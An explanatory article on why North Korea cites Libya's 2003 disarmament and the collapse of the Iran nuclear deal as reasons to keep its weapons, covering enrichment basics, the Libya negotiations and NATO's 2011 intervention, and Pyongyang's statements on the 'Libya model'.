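# North Korea's lessons from Libya's disarmament and the Iran nuclear deal's collapse

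## Nuclear bargains and the problem of trusting a promise

North Korea's leaders say that states which give up their weapons in return for American promises are later attacked or abandoned, and they cite Libya and Iran as proof. In a September 2025 speech to parliament, published as *Let Us Work Hard for the Dignity and Comprehensive Prosperity* (2025), Kim Jong Un said everyone had seen how the United States treats countries after getting them to disarm.

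Kim named no country in that passage, but he and his officials have repeatedly pointed to Iraq and Libya, as Kuhn noted in *North Korea's Kim Jong Un ready to talk* (2025). In March 2026, according to the German broadcaster DW, Kim presented the American and Israeli war on Iran as a lesson in what truly guarantees a state's existence.

Libya, under Muammar Qaddafi, announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. In 2011 rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed him. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (the Iran nuclear deal). The United States left the deal in 2018. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) lists Iran against Israel and the United States among the six interstate armed conflicts of 2025, and Israel and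 the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. The outline of these two main cases is not in dispute, but it is harder to say what they prove about American promises. That depends a good deal on how close each state was to a bomb when it made its bargain.

### Two routes to a bomb

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Getting enough of it is the biggest technical hurdle to building a weapon, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear 101*. Negotiators therefore spend much of their time on the plants that make it.

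Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element, differing slightly in weight) that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How do countries create nuclear weapons* explains that plants turn uranium into gas and spin it at high speed in centrifuges to separate out the slightly heavier uranium-238. Each pass raises the share of uranium-235 only a little, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on fuel with up to 5 per cent uranium-235. Weapon-grade uranium usually has over 90 per cent, according to the fissile materials appendix by Friederike Frieß and colleagues in Kristensen and Korda's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *World nuclear forces* (2026). The conventional line between low and high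 enrichment is 20 per cent.

Those percentages give a false picture of how much work remains, because most of the work is done at the lower levels of enrichment. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If the centrifuges lost none of those 7, reaching 5 per cent would mean removing 860 atoms of uranium-238. Reaching 20 per cent would mean removing another 105, and reaching 90 per cent only 27 more. Real plants do lose some uranium-235, and the effort per atom varies, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade.

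Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Operators must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step known as reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* rates this as easier than enrichment, because it separates different elements rather than isotopes of the same element. However, spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

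A plutonium programme is also harder to hide than a uranium enrichment programme. A running reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect, while a centrifuge hall can sit under a mountain or in an ordinary-looking building. North Korea has pursued both. Outsiders know of an enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and suspect there are others elsewhere. This complicates any bargain, because no one can verify that an undiscovered plant has closed.

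The same technologies make reactor fuel and bomb material, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in a brief on the fuel cycle. Any state that runs a reactor or an enrichment plant therefore has some latent capability, meaning the knowledge, material and equipment to build or rebuild a weapon it does not now have. Latent capability tends to outlast agreements because engineers keep what they have learned even if inspectors crate up the centrifuges and ship the uranium abroad.

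### How far Libya, Iran and North Korea had got

A state may own centrifuges or weapon drawings without being able to make fissile material. It has a working programme once its own staff produce enriched uranium or plutonium and can repair and expand the plant. To have a tested weapon, it must also build a device that sets off the material at the right instant and carry out an explosion that proves the design to its own generals and its enemies.

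In 2003 Libya had nuclear equipment but little latent capability, since it depended on outsiders to make its purchases work. Foreign smugglers had supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997, but by October 2000 the programme had installed only one complete machine. Further trials failed, partly because the technical guides were too hard for the staff to follow. Libya had made no bomb material, and it later told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that it had nobody competent to evaluate the weapon designs it had bought.

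In 2015 Iran had a working nuclear programme but no weapon. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was running roughly half of them. Until early 2014 it had enriched some uranium to 20 per cent. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would need two to three months to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The IAEA concluded at the end of 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on bomb design before the end of 2003.

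When Kim met President Donald Trump in Singapore in June 2018, they were negotiating over an arsenal that already existed. North Korea had carried out six underground nuclear tests between October 2006 and September 2017. Analysts put the yield of the last one between 50 and 250 kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb. In 2017 North Korea had also tested missiles with the range to reach the American mainland.

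This comparison doesn't quite fit Kim's wording, because Libya, Iran and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to give up. States that did give up warheads, such as South Africa and Ukraine, are separate cases. The North Korean argument combines two claims. The first is that Washington breaks its promises to states that disarm. The second is that states without a bomb get attacked and states with one do not, which could be true even if Washington kept every promise. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, was talking about the second claim when he told DW that the 2026 attack on Iran taught Pyongyang that nuclear deterrence works. That claim has exceptions. In May 2025 India struck air and missile bases in nuclear-armed Pakistan, including bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, though Kristensen and Korda note that both sides took deliberate steps to keep the fighting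 conventional.

North Korea's arsenal has kept growing. In the latest full published assessment, Kristensen and Korda estimate that by January 2026 the country had probably assembled around 60 warheads and held enough fissile material for at least 90. On 19 August 2026 Trump spoke of 57 weapons. The next day South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, gave a range of 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). He then clarified that this figure came from a private research institute and was not an official military assessment, according to IANS's *North Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). In November 2025 Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses had given a higher estimate of 127 to 150, according to Asia News Network's *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (2025).

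Much of the disagreement is about uranium. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, and independent estimates of the highly enriched uranium the country could have accumulated by the start of 2025 range from 330 to 1,860 kilograms. Anyone trying to verify North Korean disarmament would start with that uncertainty.

Kim shows no sign of wanting to bargain away his nuclear weapons. North Korea amended its constitution in 2023 to refer to its nuclear status, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* reports, and Kim now argues that disarming would be unlawful. Parliament has never defied him, however, and could presumably amend the text again. In November 2026 he toured production sites and called for more weapons, days after ignoring an offer from Trump to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear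 weapons* (2026). Feng, in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure* (2026), expects Kim to make American recognition of the arsenal a condition of any new summit.

### Why the promise is hard to believe

Washington has sought North Korea's denuclearization, the removal of its nuclear weapons and the means of making them, although the two governments have disagreed over what the word covers. A disarming state usually wants economic relief and a security assurance in return. A security assurance is a promise not to attack or overthrow the state, or a promise to help it if someone else attacks. It may be legally binding, as in a ratified treaty, or only political, as in a joint statement that the next president can drop.

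A deal that would benefit both sides can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. For example, an elderly woman owns a house and needs care, and her nephew needs a house and has time to spare. She could sign the house over to him now, and he would look after her there for the rest of her life. But once he owns it, he would gain more by selling it and moving her out. She can see that coming, so she refuses, and both lose out. Even if the nephew is sincere, he may change his mind, or die and leave the house to someone who promised nothing.

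If an aunt signs over her house in return for a promise that she can keep living there, a lawyer can write that right into the deed and a court will enforce it. A state that disarms has no comparable court, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution aimed at its conduct.

Now suppose the nephew threatens to ask a judge to declare her unfit to manage her affairs if she won't sign. The threat works only if she believes he would do it, but the more firmly she believes it, the more she wonders what would stop him from doing it after she signs. Governments face the same problem, known as the assurance dilemma. A state that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in, so a government that threatens it must also convince it that complying will prevent the punishment. It is difficult to do both. Keeping bombers at a nearby base makes the threat more believable but the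 promise less so, and withdrawing them has the opposite effect.

Kim took roughly that position in the 2025 speech, saying that the American and South Korean aim of bringing down his country's system "can never change". A leader who believed that would reject every security assurance offered, but so would one who wanted to keep the weapons for other reasons and needed a justification. The speech alone is not enough to tell which kind of leader Kim is.

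Trading weapons for a promise to be left alone also weakens a state's power to enforce that promise, because the weapons were its means of punishing a breach. A car dealer, by contrast, can repossess the car or go to court if the customer stops paying. The state also disarms within a few months and may need years to rebuild, while the other side has to keep its promise for decades, under presidents who have not yet been elected.

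How much leverage a state loses by disarming depends on what it had. Libya couldn't run its centrifuges, so it gave up a distant prospect of a bomb and very little immediate leverage. Iran kept enough latent capability to respond to a broken promise by enriching again, and it did so. On 17 May 2025 it held 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the IAEA figures that Frieß and colleagues give in their appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. With further enrichment, that would be enough for nearly ten bombs by the agency's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The stock did not deter the attack on Iran the following month, and may have helped provoke it. North Korea would be giving up far more than either country, though it would still have the artillery within range of Seoul that made war dangerous long before its first nuclear test.

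The state offering concessions also has reason to worry, because the disarming state can accept them and keep a few warheads hidden. A common remedy is to divide disarmament into steps and reward each one before the next begins. Formal models of disarmament deals examine when this is enough.

### Timeline, 1994–2026

- **October 1994:** The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework.
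- **December 1994:** Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sign the Budapest Memorandum.
- **January 2003:** North Korea announces its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- **March 2003:** The United States and its allies invade Iraq.
- **December 2003:** Libya announces that it will give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.
- **September 2005:** North Korea commits itself to abandoning its nuclear weapons at the Six-Party Talks.
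- **October 2006:** North Korea carries out its first nuclear test.
- **March 2011:** Western air strikes on Libya begin.
- **October 2011:** Libyan rebels kill Qaddafi.
- **July 2015:** Iran and six world powers conclude the Iran nuclear deal.
- **September 2017:** North Korea carries out its sixth nuclear test.
- **May 2018:** The United States leaves the Iran nuclear deal.
- **June 2018:** Trump and Kim meet in Singapore.
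- **February 2019:** Trump and Kim meet in Hanoi and reach no agreement.
- **June 2019:** Trump and Kim meet at the inter-Korean border.
- **2023:** North Korea writes its nuclear status into its constitution.
- **June 2025:** Israel, and then the United States, attack Iran.
- **September 2025:** UN sanctions on Iran return.
- **February 2026:** The United States and Israel go to war with Iran.
- **March 2026:** Kim rejects trading disarmament for security assurances.
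- **December 2026:** Kim makes a state visit to Beijing.

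## Libya: what it gave up in 2003 and why Qaddafi fell in 2011

Libya's disarmament grew out of a dispute about terrorism. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 when Qaddafi refused to hand them over. The United States already had its own sanctions on Libya and wanted Qaddafi out of power. Its aircraft had bombed one of his homes in 1986, after an attack on a Berlin nightclub full of American soldiers.

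In *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter on the Libyan negotiations, the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that the American wish to overthrow Qaddafi ruled out a deal until 1998. In August of that year, Washington and London offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the two Lockerbie bombing suspects for trial in the Netherlands. American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Qaddafi could therefore settle the Lockerbie case and see whether Washington and London kept their word before he made any concessions on weapons. He handed over the suspects in April 1999, and the UN suspended its sanctions.

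Libya settled the rest of the case in August 2003, when it accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim. It kept some leverage by paying in instalments tied to steps by the UN and the United States, but it set no such schedule for handing over its centrifuges. For each victim, it would pay $4 million once the UN formally lifted its sanctions, $4 million once the United States lifted its own, and $2 million once Washington took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

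### From secret talks to the removal of equipment

American, British and Libyan officials began secret talks in May 1999. The Americans suspended them during the 2000 presidential campaign for fear of leaks and resumed them in October 2001. Meanwhile, Qaddafi kept buying nuclear equipment. In late 2001 or early 2002, Matuq M. Matuq, the head of his nuclear programme, paid A. Q. Khan's smuggling network between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant. Khan had led Pakistan's enrichment work.

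In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to talk openly about its weapons of mass destruction. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met Libyan officials in April, May and August but made little progress. In September they met Qaddafi, who angrily denied having such weapons.

A month later the two agencies intercepted the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya, in the Italian port of Taranto. Five of its containers, listed on the manifest as "used machine parts", held centrifuge equipment from Malaysia. The agencies removed the containers and let the ship sail on. John Bolton, a hawkish State Department official who knew nothing of the talks, planned a press conference about the seizure, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. Allen and Kappes flew to Libya on 7 October and showed the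 evidence privately to Musa Kusa, Qaddafi's intelligence chief.

Within two weeks Libya let in a team of British and American specialists, though its officials still said they wanted only nuclear power. On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Matuq and Khan discussing centrifuges. During a second visit in early December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over the warhead designs they had bought from Khan.

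On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical programmes. It also agreed to keep no missile with a range above 300 kilometres, admit inspectors at once and disclose its dealings with the nuclear black market, according to the Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*.

On 22 January 2004 American transport planes carried about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment from Libya to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. More than 1,000 other centrifuge and missile parts followed in March, and by September everything Khan's network had supplied was gone. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, counted ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites that Libya had opened to inspection. They called the case a model for ending a weapons programme by changing a regime's behaviour without removing the regime.

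The chemical weapons took much longer to eliminate. Libya declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent, some 1,390 tonnes of precursor chemicals and more than 3,500 empty munitions. It soon destroyed the munitions, but it had destroyed only about half of the mustard agent when the 2011 uprising stopped the work.

### How far the programme had got

The IAEA spent nearly five years checking Libya's account. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) concludes that Libya could not design or make the components of a nuclear weapon, and inspectors found no sign that anyone had tried. Libyan staff had begun linking their older centrifuges into groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines. The agency reported that they finished none of these groups, although Pauly describes the smallest as operational. Libya had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Parts for these arrived in large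 quantities from December 2002, but they never included a rotor, the fast-spinning tube that separates uranium isotopes.

Libya was short of usable uranium too. It had bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That gas held roughly 1.35 tonnes of natural uranium, of which less than 10 kilograms was uranium-235. Even perfect centrifuges would have extracted less than half of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. Libya had far more uranium as ore concentrate, having imported 2,263 tonnes of it from Niger between 1978 and 1981. But the conversion plant it had bought from a Japanese company was not designed to make the gas, and nobody ever operated it.

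Libya's leaders seem to have thought they were much closer to a bomb than they were. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006 and describes the interviews in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. Saif al-Islam and Matuq both estimated that Libya had been five years away from a weapon. She calls this clearly unrealistic, and both men had an interest in making the concession look large. But if Qaddafi believed their estimate, he thought he was giving up a good deal more than he was.

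### Promises and rewards

| What Libya wanted | What Britain and the United States offered | What Libya got |
|---|---|---|
| An end to UN sanctions | An end to them in return for the Lockerbie suspects (1998) | Suspension in April 1999, full removal in September 2003 |
| An end to American sanctions | Relief in return for the nuclear and chemical programmes | Removal of most sanctions in April 2004 |
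| Diplomatic acceptance | Better relations, in general terms (December 2003) | Full relations with the United States in May 2006, removal from the terrorism list in June 2006, election to the Security Council in October 2007 |
| A non-aggression pact or other guarantee | No guarantee until Libya had disarmed (2003) | A British letter in June 2006, with no American equivalent |

(Pauly dates the lifting of American sanctions to April 2005, but President George W. Bush announced it in April 2004.)

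Libya also escaped punishment for two decades of secret nuclear work. In March 2004 the IAEA's board reported the violations to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting them (UN Security Council, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2004).

Many Libyan officials still felt cheated. They told Braut-Hegghammer that the economic revival they had hoped for had not come and that other governments treated them as second-class participants in international meetings. In 2009 Qaddafi held up a promised shipment of enriched uranium out of the country, which was about the only nuclear leverage Libya had left. The uranium was fuel for a Soviet-built research reactor, and Libya had never enriched any itself. Saif al-Islam said that frustration with the rewards for disarming was one of the main reasons for the delay.

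### Whether Libya had a security assurance

Libya asked for a non-aggression pact early in the 2003 talks, and the British and Americans replied that it had to disarm before they would guarantee anything. They offered personal reassurance instead. William Burns, the American diplomat who led the talks in 2001, had already told the Libyans that Washington had no interest in regime change. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi promising a positive response if he disarmed, and Bush sent a message expressing a "personal desire for friendship". When Qaddafi asked Kappes in October 2003 whether the United States would keep its commitments, Kappes answered that the president was a man of his word.

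Qaddafi had all but agreed to the announcement when American troops captured Saddam Hussein in mid-December, and he then tried to postpone it. On 17 or 18 December Blair gave him a last reassurance in a half-hour telephone call, saying that the United States and Britain would "respond positively" if he was explicit about his weapons programmes and his determination to eliminate them. The phrase could mean anything from lifting sanctions to defending him against a coup.

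Libyans later disagreed about what security guarantees, if any, the country had been given. Saif al-Islam told the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* that the United States had offered security guarantees. Braut-Hegghammer concluded from her interviews that Libya sought a guarantee and never received one, though she thinks it remains unclear exactly what the negotiators promised and how each side understood it.

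Britain gave Libya written assurances in a Joint Letter on Peace and Security, which Kim Howells, a junior foreign minister, signed in Tripoli on 26 June 2006. The full text appears in the UN Security Council's *Lettre datée du 28 juin 2006* (2006). Both governments promised not to use or threaten force against each other's territory or political independence, and to settle disputes through dialogue without interfering in domestic affairs. They also recalled a commitment to each other not to organise or encourage civil unrest. Britain undertook to help strengthen Libya's defences and to seek Security Council action if anyone attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, but it did not promise to fight on Libya's behalf.

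Two and a half years after agreeing to disarm, Libya had a written security assurance from Britain but only informal ones from the United States, whose military was the one Qaddafi feared. Nguyen's *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances* cites an American official who said in August 2006 that it was premature to consider an arrangement involving Washington directly.

### Why Qaddafi agreed

The Libyans had revealed the most secret parts of their weapons programme before American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and the capture made Qaddafi hesitate. Vice President Dick Cheney got this order wrong during the 2004 election campaign, when he often told audiences that Qaddafi had gone public five days after the capture.

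The claim that the invasion of Iraq frightened Qaddafi into a deal is harder to dismiss. Talks on the weapons began in March 2003, shortly before the invasion, but it was already easy to foresee. Qaddafi told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that month that nobody could say whether he would be a target. But fear could also discourage him from disarming. When his foreign minister raised the subject, Qaddafi said that foreigners would "laugh at us" and document Libya's weapons, then use them to implicate him as they had Saddam. He had also reacted to an earlier threat by buying more. In 2001, by the foreign minister's account, Bush sent word through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons himself if Qaddafi did not get rid of them. Matuq's big payment to Khan came at around the same time or soon after.

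Libya had also shown interest in a deal long before the Iraq war. Officials told Braut-Hegghammer that they had tried to offer up the programme before the UN imposed sanctions in 1992. Martin Indyk, who took part in the talks under President Bill Clinton, wrote that Libya made a similar offer in 1999. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, give much of the credit to this longer diplomacy. In their view, pressure worked once Washington combined a credible threat with limited demands and real rewards, and once Libya's elite wanted an opening to the West.

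Others put sanctions first. Ray Takeyh, writing for the Center for American Progress, credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy rather than pre-emptive war. Wyn Bowen, a British scholar of proliferation whom Pauly quotes, argued that the Libyans most wanted an end to American sanctions, which only Washington could lift. The economic damage was clear in 2003, when Libya pumped half as much oil as at its 1970s peak and a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. But Libya had lived with American sanctions for many years, and the UN had suspended its own in 1999, so sanctions explain why Qaddafi wanted a bargain much better than why he took one in December 2003.

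Pauly argues that Qaddafi held out until he believed that confessing would not get him attacked. The negotiators kept the talks secret from Israel and from American hardliners such as Bolton, who might have wrecked them. They also showed the Libyans what London and Washington already knew, so each admission revealed little new. Above all, they kept quiet about the BBC China when they could have used it as a pretext for war. Saif al-Islam said that this discretion persuaded his father that the two governments were acting in good faith.

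This account is weakest on evidence from the Libyan side. Pauly acknowledges that there is less direct evidence of how Tripoli read these signals than of the efforts to send them, and one of the main witnesses is Saif al-Islam, who had championed the deal. The seizure also showed Qaddafi that Western spies were inside the only network that could sell him a bomb, which made the programme worth less to him whether or not he trusted Blair. This effect is hard to separate from that of the signals, because both came from the same seizure. Handling the seizure privately still mattered, since a public accusation would have given Qaddafi the same bad news about his supplier and every reason to expect an attack.

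### The uprising and the NATO campaign

Protests broke out in the eastern Libyan city of Benghazi in mid-February 2011, soon after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. The protests quickly became an armed revolt. Qaddafi's forces counter-attacked, and by mid-March they were closing in on Benghazi. On 17 March the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorised member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded an occupation force. Russia and China abstained. Two days later an American-led coalition began striking Qaddafi's air defences and armoured columns, and NATO took command at the end of the month.

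In April President Barack Obama and the leaders of Britain and France wrote together that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Qaddafi in power. NATO kept bombing his forces long after the threat to Benghazi had passed, and the rebels captured Tripoli in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck Qaddafi's convoy as he fled his home town of Sirte, and rebels caught and killed him. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a summary of research by the political scientist Alan Kuperman, argues that NATO's main aim was to overthrow the regime rather than to protect civilians.

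The 2003 bargain hardly came up when Obama's advisers debated the war. Pauly compared the memoirs of those involved and found no sign that any senior official had raised it. Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the conversation moved on. Burns, by then a senior State Department official, credited Qaddafi with keeping his side of the deal on terrorism and nuclear weapons.

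Pauly concludes that both Britain and the United States broke their promises to Libya. Britain had a defence for using force, because the ban in the 2006 letter closely follows the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise military action. Its actions are harder to reconcile with the promises about unrest and interference. Britain sent officers to advise the rebels in Benghazi, and its aircraft helped them win.

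Washington told Qaddafi that if he gave up his centrifuges, it would not overthrow him over his weapons. Nobody promised to leave him alone if he shelled a rebellious city, so Obama's officials could fairly say that they went to war over something the deal had never covered. Qaddafi probably didn't think the deal had that exception. Years before the war, his son Saif al-Islam said that one of his father's greatest worries about disarming was that it would make it easier for Western powers to back a popular uprising against him.

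During the bombing Qaddafi cited his disarmament as a reason for NATO to stop. Saif al-Islam and other officials said that they regretted it.

### Would a bomb have saved Qaddafi?

This would have required Libya to have a usable weapon by March 2011, a little over seven years after it gave up the programme. Saif al-Islam and Matuq's estimate would have put the first bomb in about 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said in December 2003 that his "gut feeling" was three to seven years. Libya had already paid for a complete plant with 10,000 advanced centrifuges, which would have made a great difference. Braut-Hegghammer herself wrote in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich 2013) that the programme was rapidly approaching the operational stage, because Khan was selling Libya what its own engineers could not make.

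That dependence is also the main reason a Libyan bomb by 2011 was very unlikely. The CIA had an informant in Khan's network and had listened to a conversation between Khan and Matuq. Libya was waiting for rotors, more uranium gas and someone who could explain the warhead drawings, and the network that was supposed to supply them was about to collapse. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer 2016) describes a programme that failed repeatedly for three decades. Even if Qaddafi had found new suppliers, the United States now knew what he was doing and could have bombed the plant, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

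If Qaddafi had somehow got a nuclear weapon, it might well have kept NATO out. Braut-Hegghammer thinks foreign governments would have been much more reluctant to bomb a nuclear-armed Libya. Experts at a 2012 workshop, whose discussions appear in the volume with Perkovich, also thought the intervention might not have happened. Obama's advisers were already divided, with Vice President Joe Biden and Defense Secretary Robert Gates opposed to intervening, and no vital American interest was at stake. Even a small risk of losing a fleet or an Italian air base would have strengthened the opponents' case.

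Even a crude bomb would not necessarily have given Libya a deterrent. Its Scud-B missiles had a range of about 300 kilometres and could not reach mainland Europe. Having one or two warheads in a country sliding into civil war might also have tempted outsiders to seize them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted the absence of nuclear weapons that could be used or lost in the chaos as a benefit of the 2003 deal. Libya still had some mustard agent in 2011, including filled artillery shells that it seems to have hidden from inspectors. This did not stop NATO from intervening, although mustard agent is a far smaller threat than a nuclear weapon.

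A bomb would not have stopped the revolt either. Qaddafi could hardly have used it on Benghazi, and the protesters would have had little reason to think he might. But he may not have needed a bomb to defeat the rebels, since his army was winning when the air strikes began. Kuperman estimated, in a talk summarised in the Strauss Center's *Did the Military Intervention in Libya Succeed?*, that without outside intervention the war would have ended after six weeks instead of lasting another seven months. If he is right, a bomb that deterred only NATO would have been enough to save Qaddafi in 2011. The estimate assumes that the fall of Benghazi would have finished the rebellion, but Syria's rebels lost most of their cities to Bashar al-Assad and still overthrew him in 2024.

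Rebecca Johnson, a British disarmament campaigner, considers the whole lesson baseless. She argues that Libya never had a significant nuclear programme, so nuclear disarmament could not have led to Qaddafi's death. She is probably right about the cause, because what Libya shipped to Tennessee would not have protected him. But the intervention may still have harmed non-proliferation. Bush and Blair had deliberately presented Libya as an example to others, and the 2006 letter repeated that hope. A government weighing a similar offer would care much more about how they and their successors treated a ruler who had accepted one than about how many working centrifuges he had surrendered.

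The damage is hard to measure because other governments were already wary. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, and Braut-Hegghammer thought it clear even before 2011 that other states would be reluctant to follow Libya. The war gave them a much stronger argument against disarming. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, told an audience that Iran would not go the way of Libya, and North Korea called Libya's disarmament an invasion tactic, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*.

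## What North Korea has said about Libya, and the 2018 dispute over the "Libya model"

North Korea rejected the Libyan example three weeks after Libya agreed to disarm, and seven years before Western aircraft bombed Qaddafi's army. On 9 January 2004, a Foreign Ministry spokesman told the state-run Korean Central News Agency (KCNA) that expecting North Korea to change its stand was "as foolish as expecting a shower from a clear sky", UPI (2004) reported. He accused Washington of "hyping recent developments in some Middle East countries", which he said it had orchestrated. China Daily (2004) took him to mean Libya and Iran, which had both just agreed to intrusive inspections.

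Qaddafi's overthrow gave North Korea a much better argument for refusing to follow Libya, but it cannot explain the original refusal, which came earlier.

### The example Washington offered in 2004

American officials pressed the comparison anyway. In March 2004 John Bolton, then the State Department's top arms control official, told Congress that Libya showed how a country could give up its weapons "without regime change", according to the Nautilus Institute's summary of the hearing (2004). Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, said she hoped Kim Jong Il, Kim Jong Un's father and predecessor, would talk to Qaddafi.

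Bolton made the case in Seoul on 21 July, in a speech published as *Lessons from Libya and North Korea's Strategic Choice* (2004). He called Libya "empirical proof" of how the United States treats regimes that change their behaviour. He said North Korea should believe American promises, first of all because the United States had kept its promises to Libya. He also wanted North Korea to disarm as quickly as Libya, which had not negotiated a freeze and had given up most of its programme within a few months.

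In a less reassuring part of the speech, Bolton said that the United States and Britain "did not offer specific promises or rewards to the Libyans", only the benefits that come naturally to a state that stops being a pariah. He meant this as a principle, since he thought rewarding states for returning to their obligations would encourage others to break theirs. To a government weighing the same offer, it also meant that Washington had made Libya very few promises it could later be accused of breaking.

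In the speech, Bolton called Qaddafi's fears of an American invasion "unjustified", but also said that no option was off the table for North Korea. At a press conference the same day, he credited the Libya deal largely to the impending invasion of Iraq, the seizure of the BBC China's cargo and the capture of Saddam Hussein (*Press Conference at the U.S. Embassy Information Resource Center Seoul*, 2004). So he told reporters that fear had made Libya give in, even though he was telling North Korea that it had nothing to fear from the United States.

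A reporter asked Bolton whether he was comfortable with Kim Jong Il staying in power after a settlement. Bolton answered that South Africa and Ukraine had given up nuclear weapons only when their regimes changed, but that Libya proved a government could disarm and "remain in power". He said Washington wanted the same result in North Korea. The prospect of keeping power was probably what made the Libyan example most attractive to Pyongyang, and it lost its credibility when Gaddafi was overthrown in 2011.

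Han Sung-ryol, North Korea's deputy ambassador to the UN, had already said that his country was "not interested" in the Libyan model. Bolton quoted him in the speech, along with his complaint that the Americans and British had negotiated with Libya for eight months while Washington had held no such talks with Pyongyang. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American proposal "nothing but a sham offer", according to The Washington Times (2004). He said it was a "daydream" to expect North Korea to lay down its arms first when the two countries were still technically at war. The Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty. The spokesman also said North Korea would freeze its nuclear facilities, as a first step towards dismantling them, if Washington supplied energy aid, lifted sanctions and took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

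Walsh (2004) suggested in *The Libyan-North Korean Connection* that if the United States proved a reliable partner to Libya, the North Koreans might conclude that an agreement with it was possible. He did not expect this to happen soon, because he reasoned that Washington would have to keep treating Libya well for years before the example had much influence on North Korea.

North Korea may also have advised Libya. Saif al-Islam, Qaddafi's son, said in 2011 that both Pyongyang and Tehran had strongly urged Libya not to disarm, according to a guest column by A. B. Abrams in Daily NK (2021). Saif al-Islam was speaking during the bombing, when he had good reason to describe disarmament as a mistake that others had warned against.

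### North Korean statements from 2011 to 2016

Air strikes on Libya began on 19 March 2011, and a spokesman for North Korea's Foreign Ministry responded on 22 March. *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* (Griswold, 2011), an article in a small American communist newspaper sympathetic to Pyongyang, reproduced the main passage of his statement. The spokesman said that Washington had used "such sweet words as 'guarantee of security' and 'improvement of relations'" to make Libya disarm, and had then "swallowed it up by force". He concluded that a country can keep the peace only by building up its own strength, and that North Korea had therefore been right to adopt songun, its policy of putting the military first. Deccan Herald also quoted him as calling the air assault "a hideous crime against humanity" that should stop at once.

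The English versions differ slightly. Libya's nuclear dismantlement is "a mode of aggression" in Griswold's text and "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" in McDonald (2011), *North Korea Suggests Libya Should Have Kept Nuclear Program*. In both, the spokesman accuses Washington of disarming Libya in order to attack it. The evidence doesn't support that accusation. The United States spent the years after 2003 restoring relations with Qaddafi, and Obama's advisers barely thought about the nuclear bargain when they decided to bomb him. The spokesman also exaggerated the "guarantee of security", since only Britain had given Libya a written assurance.

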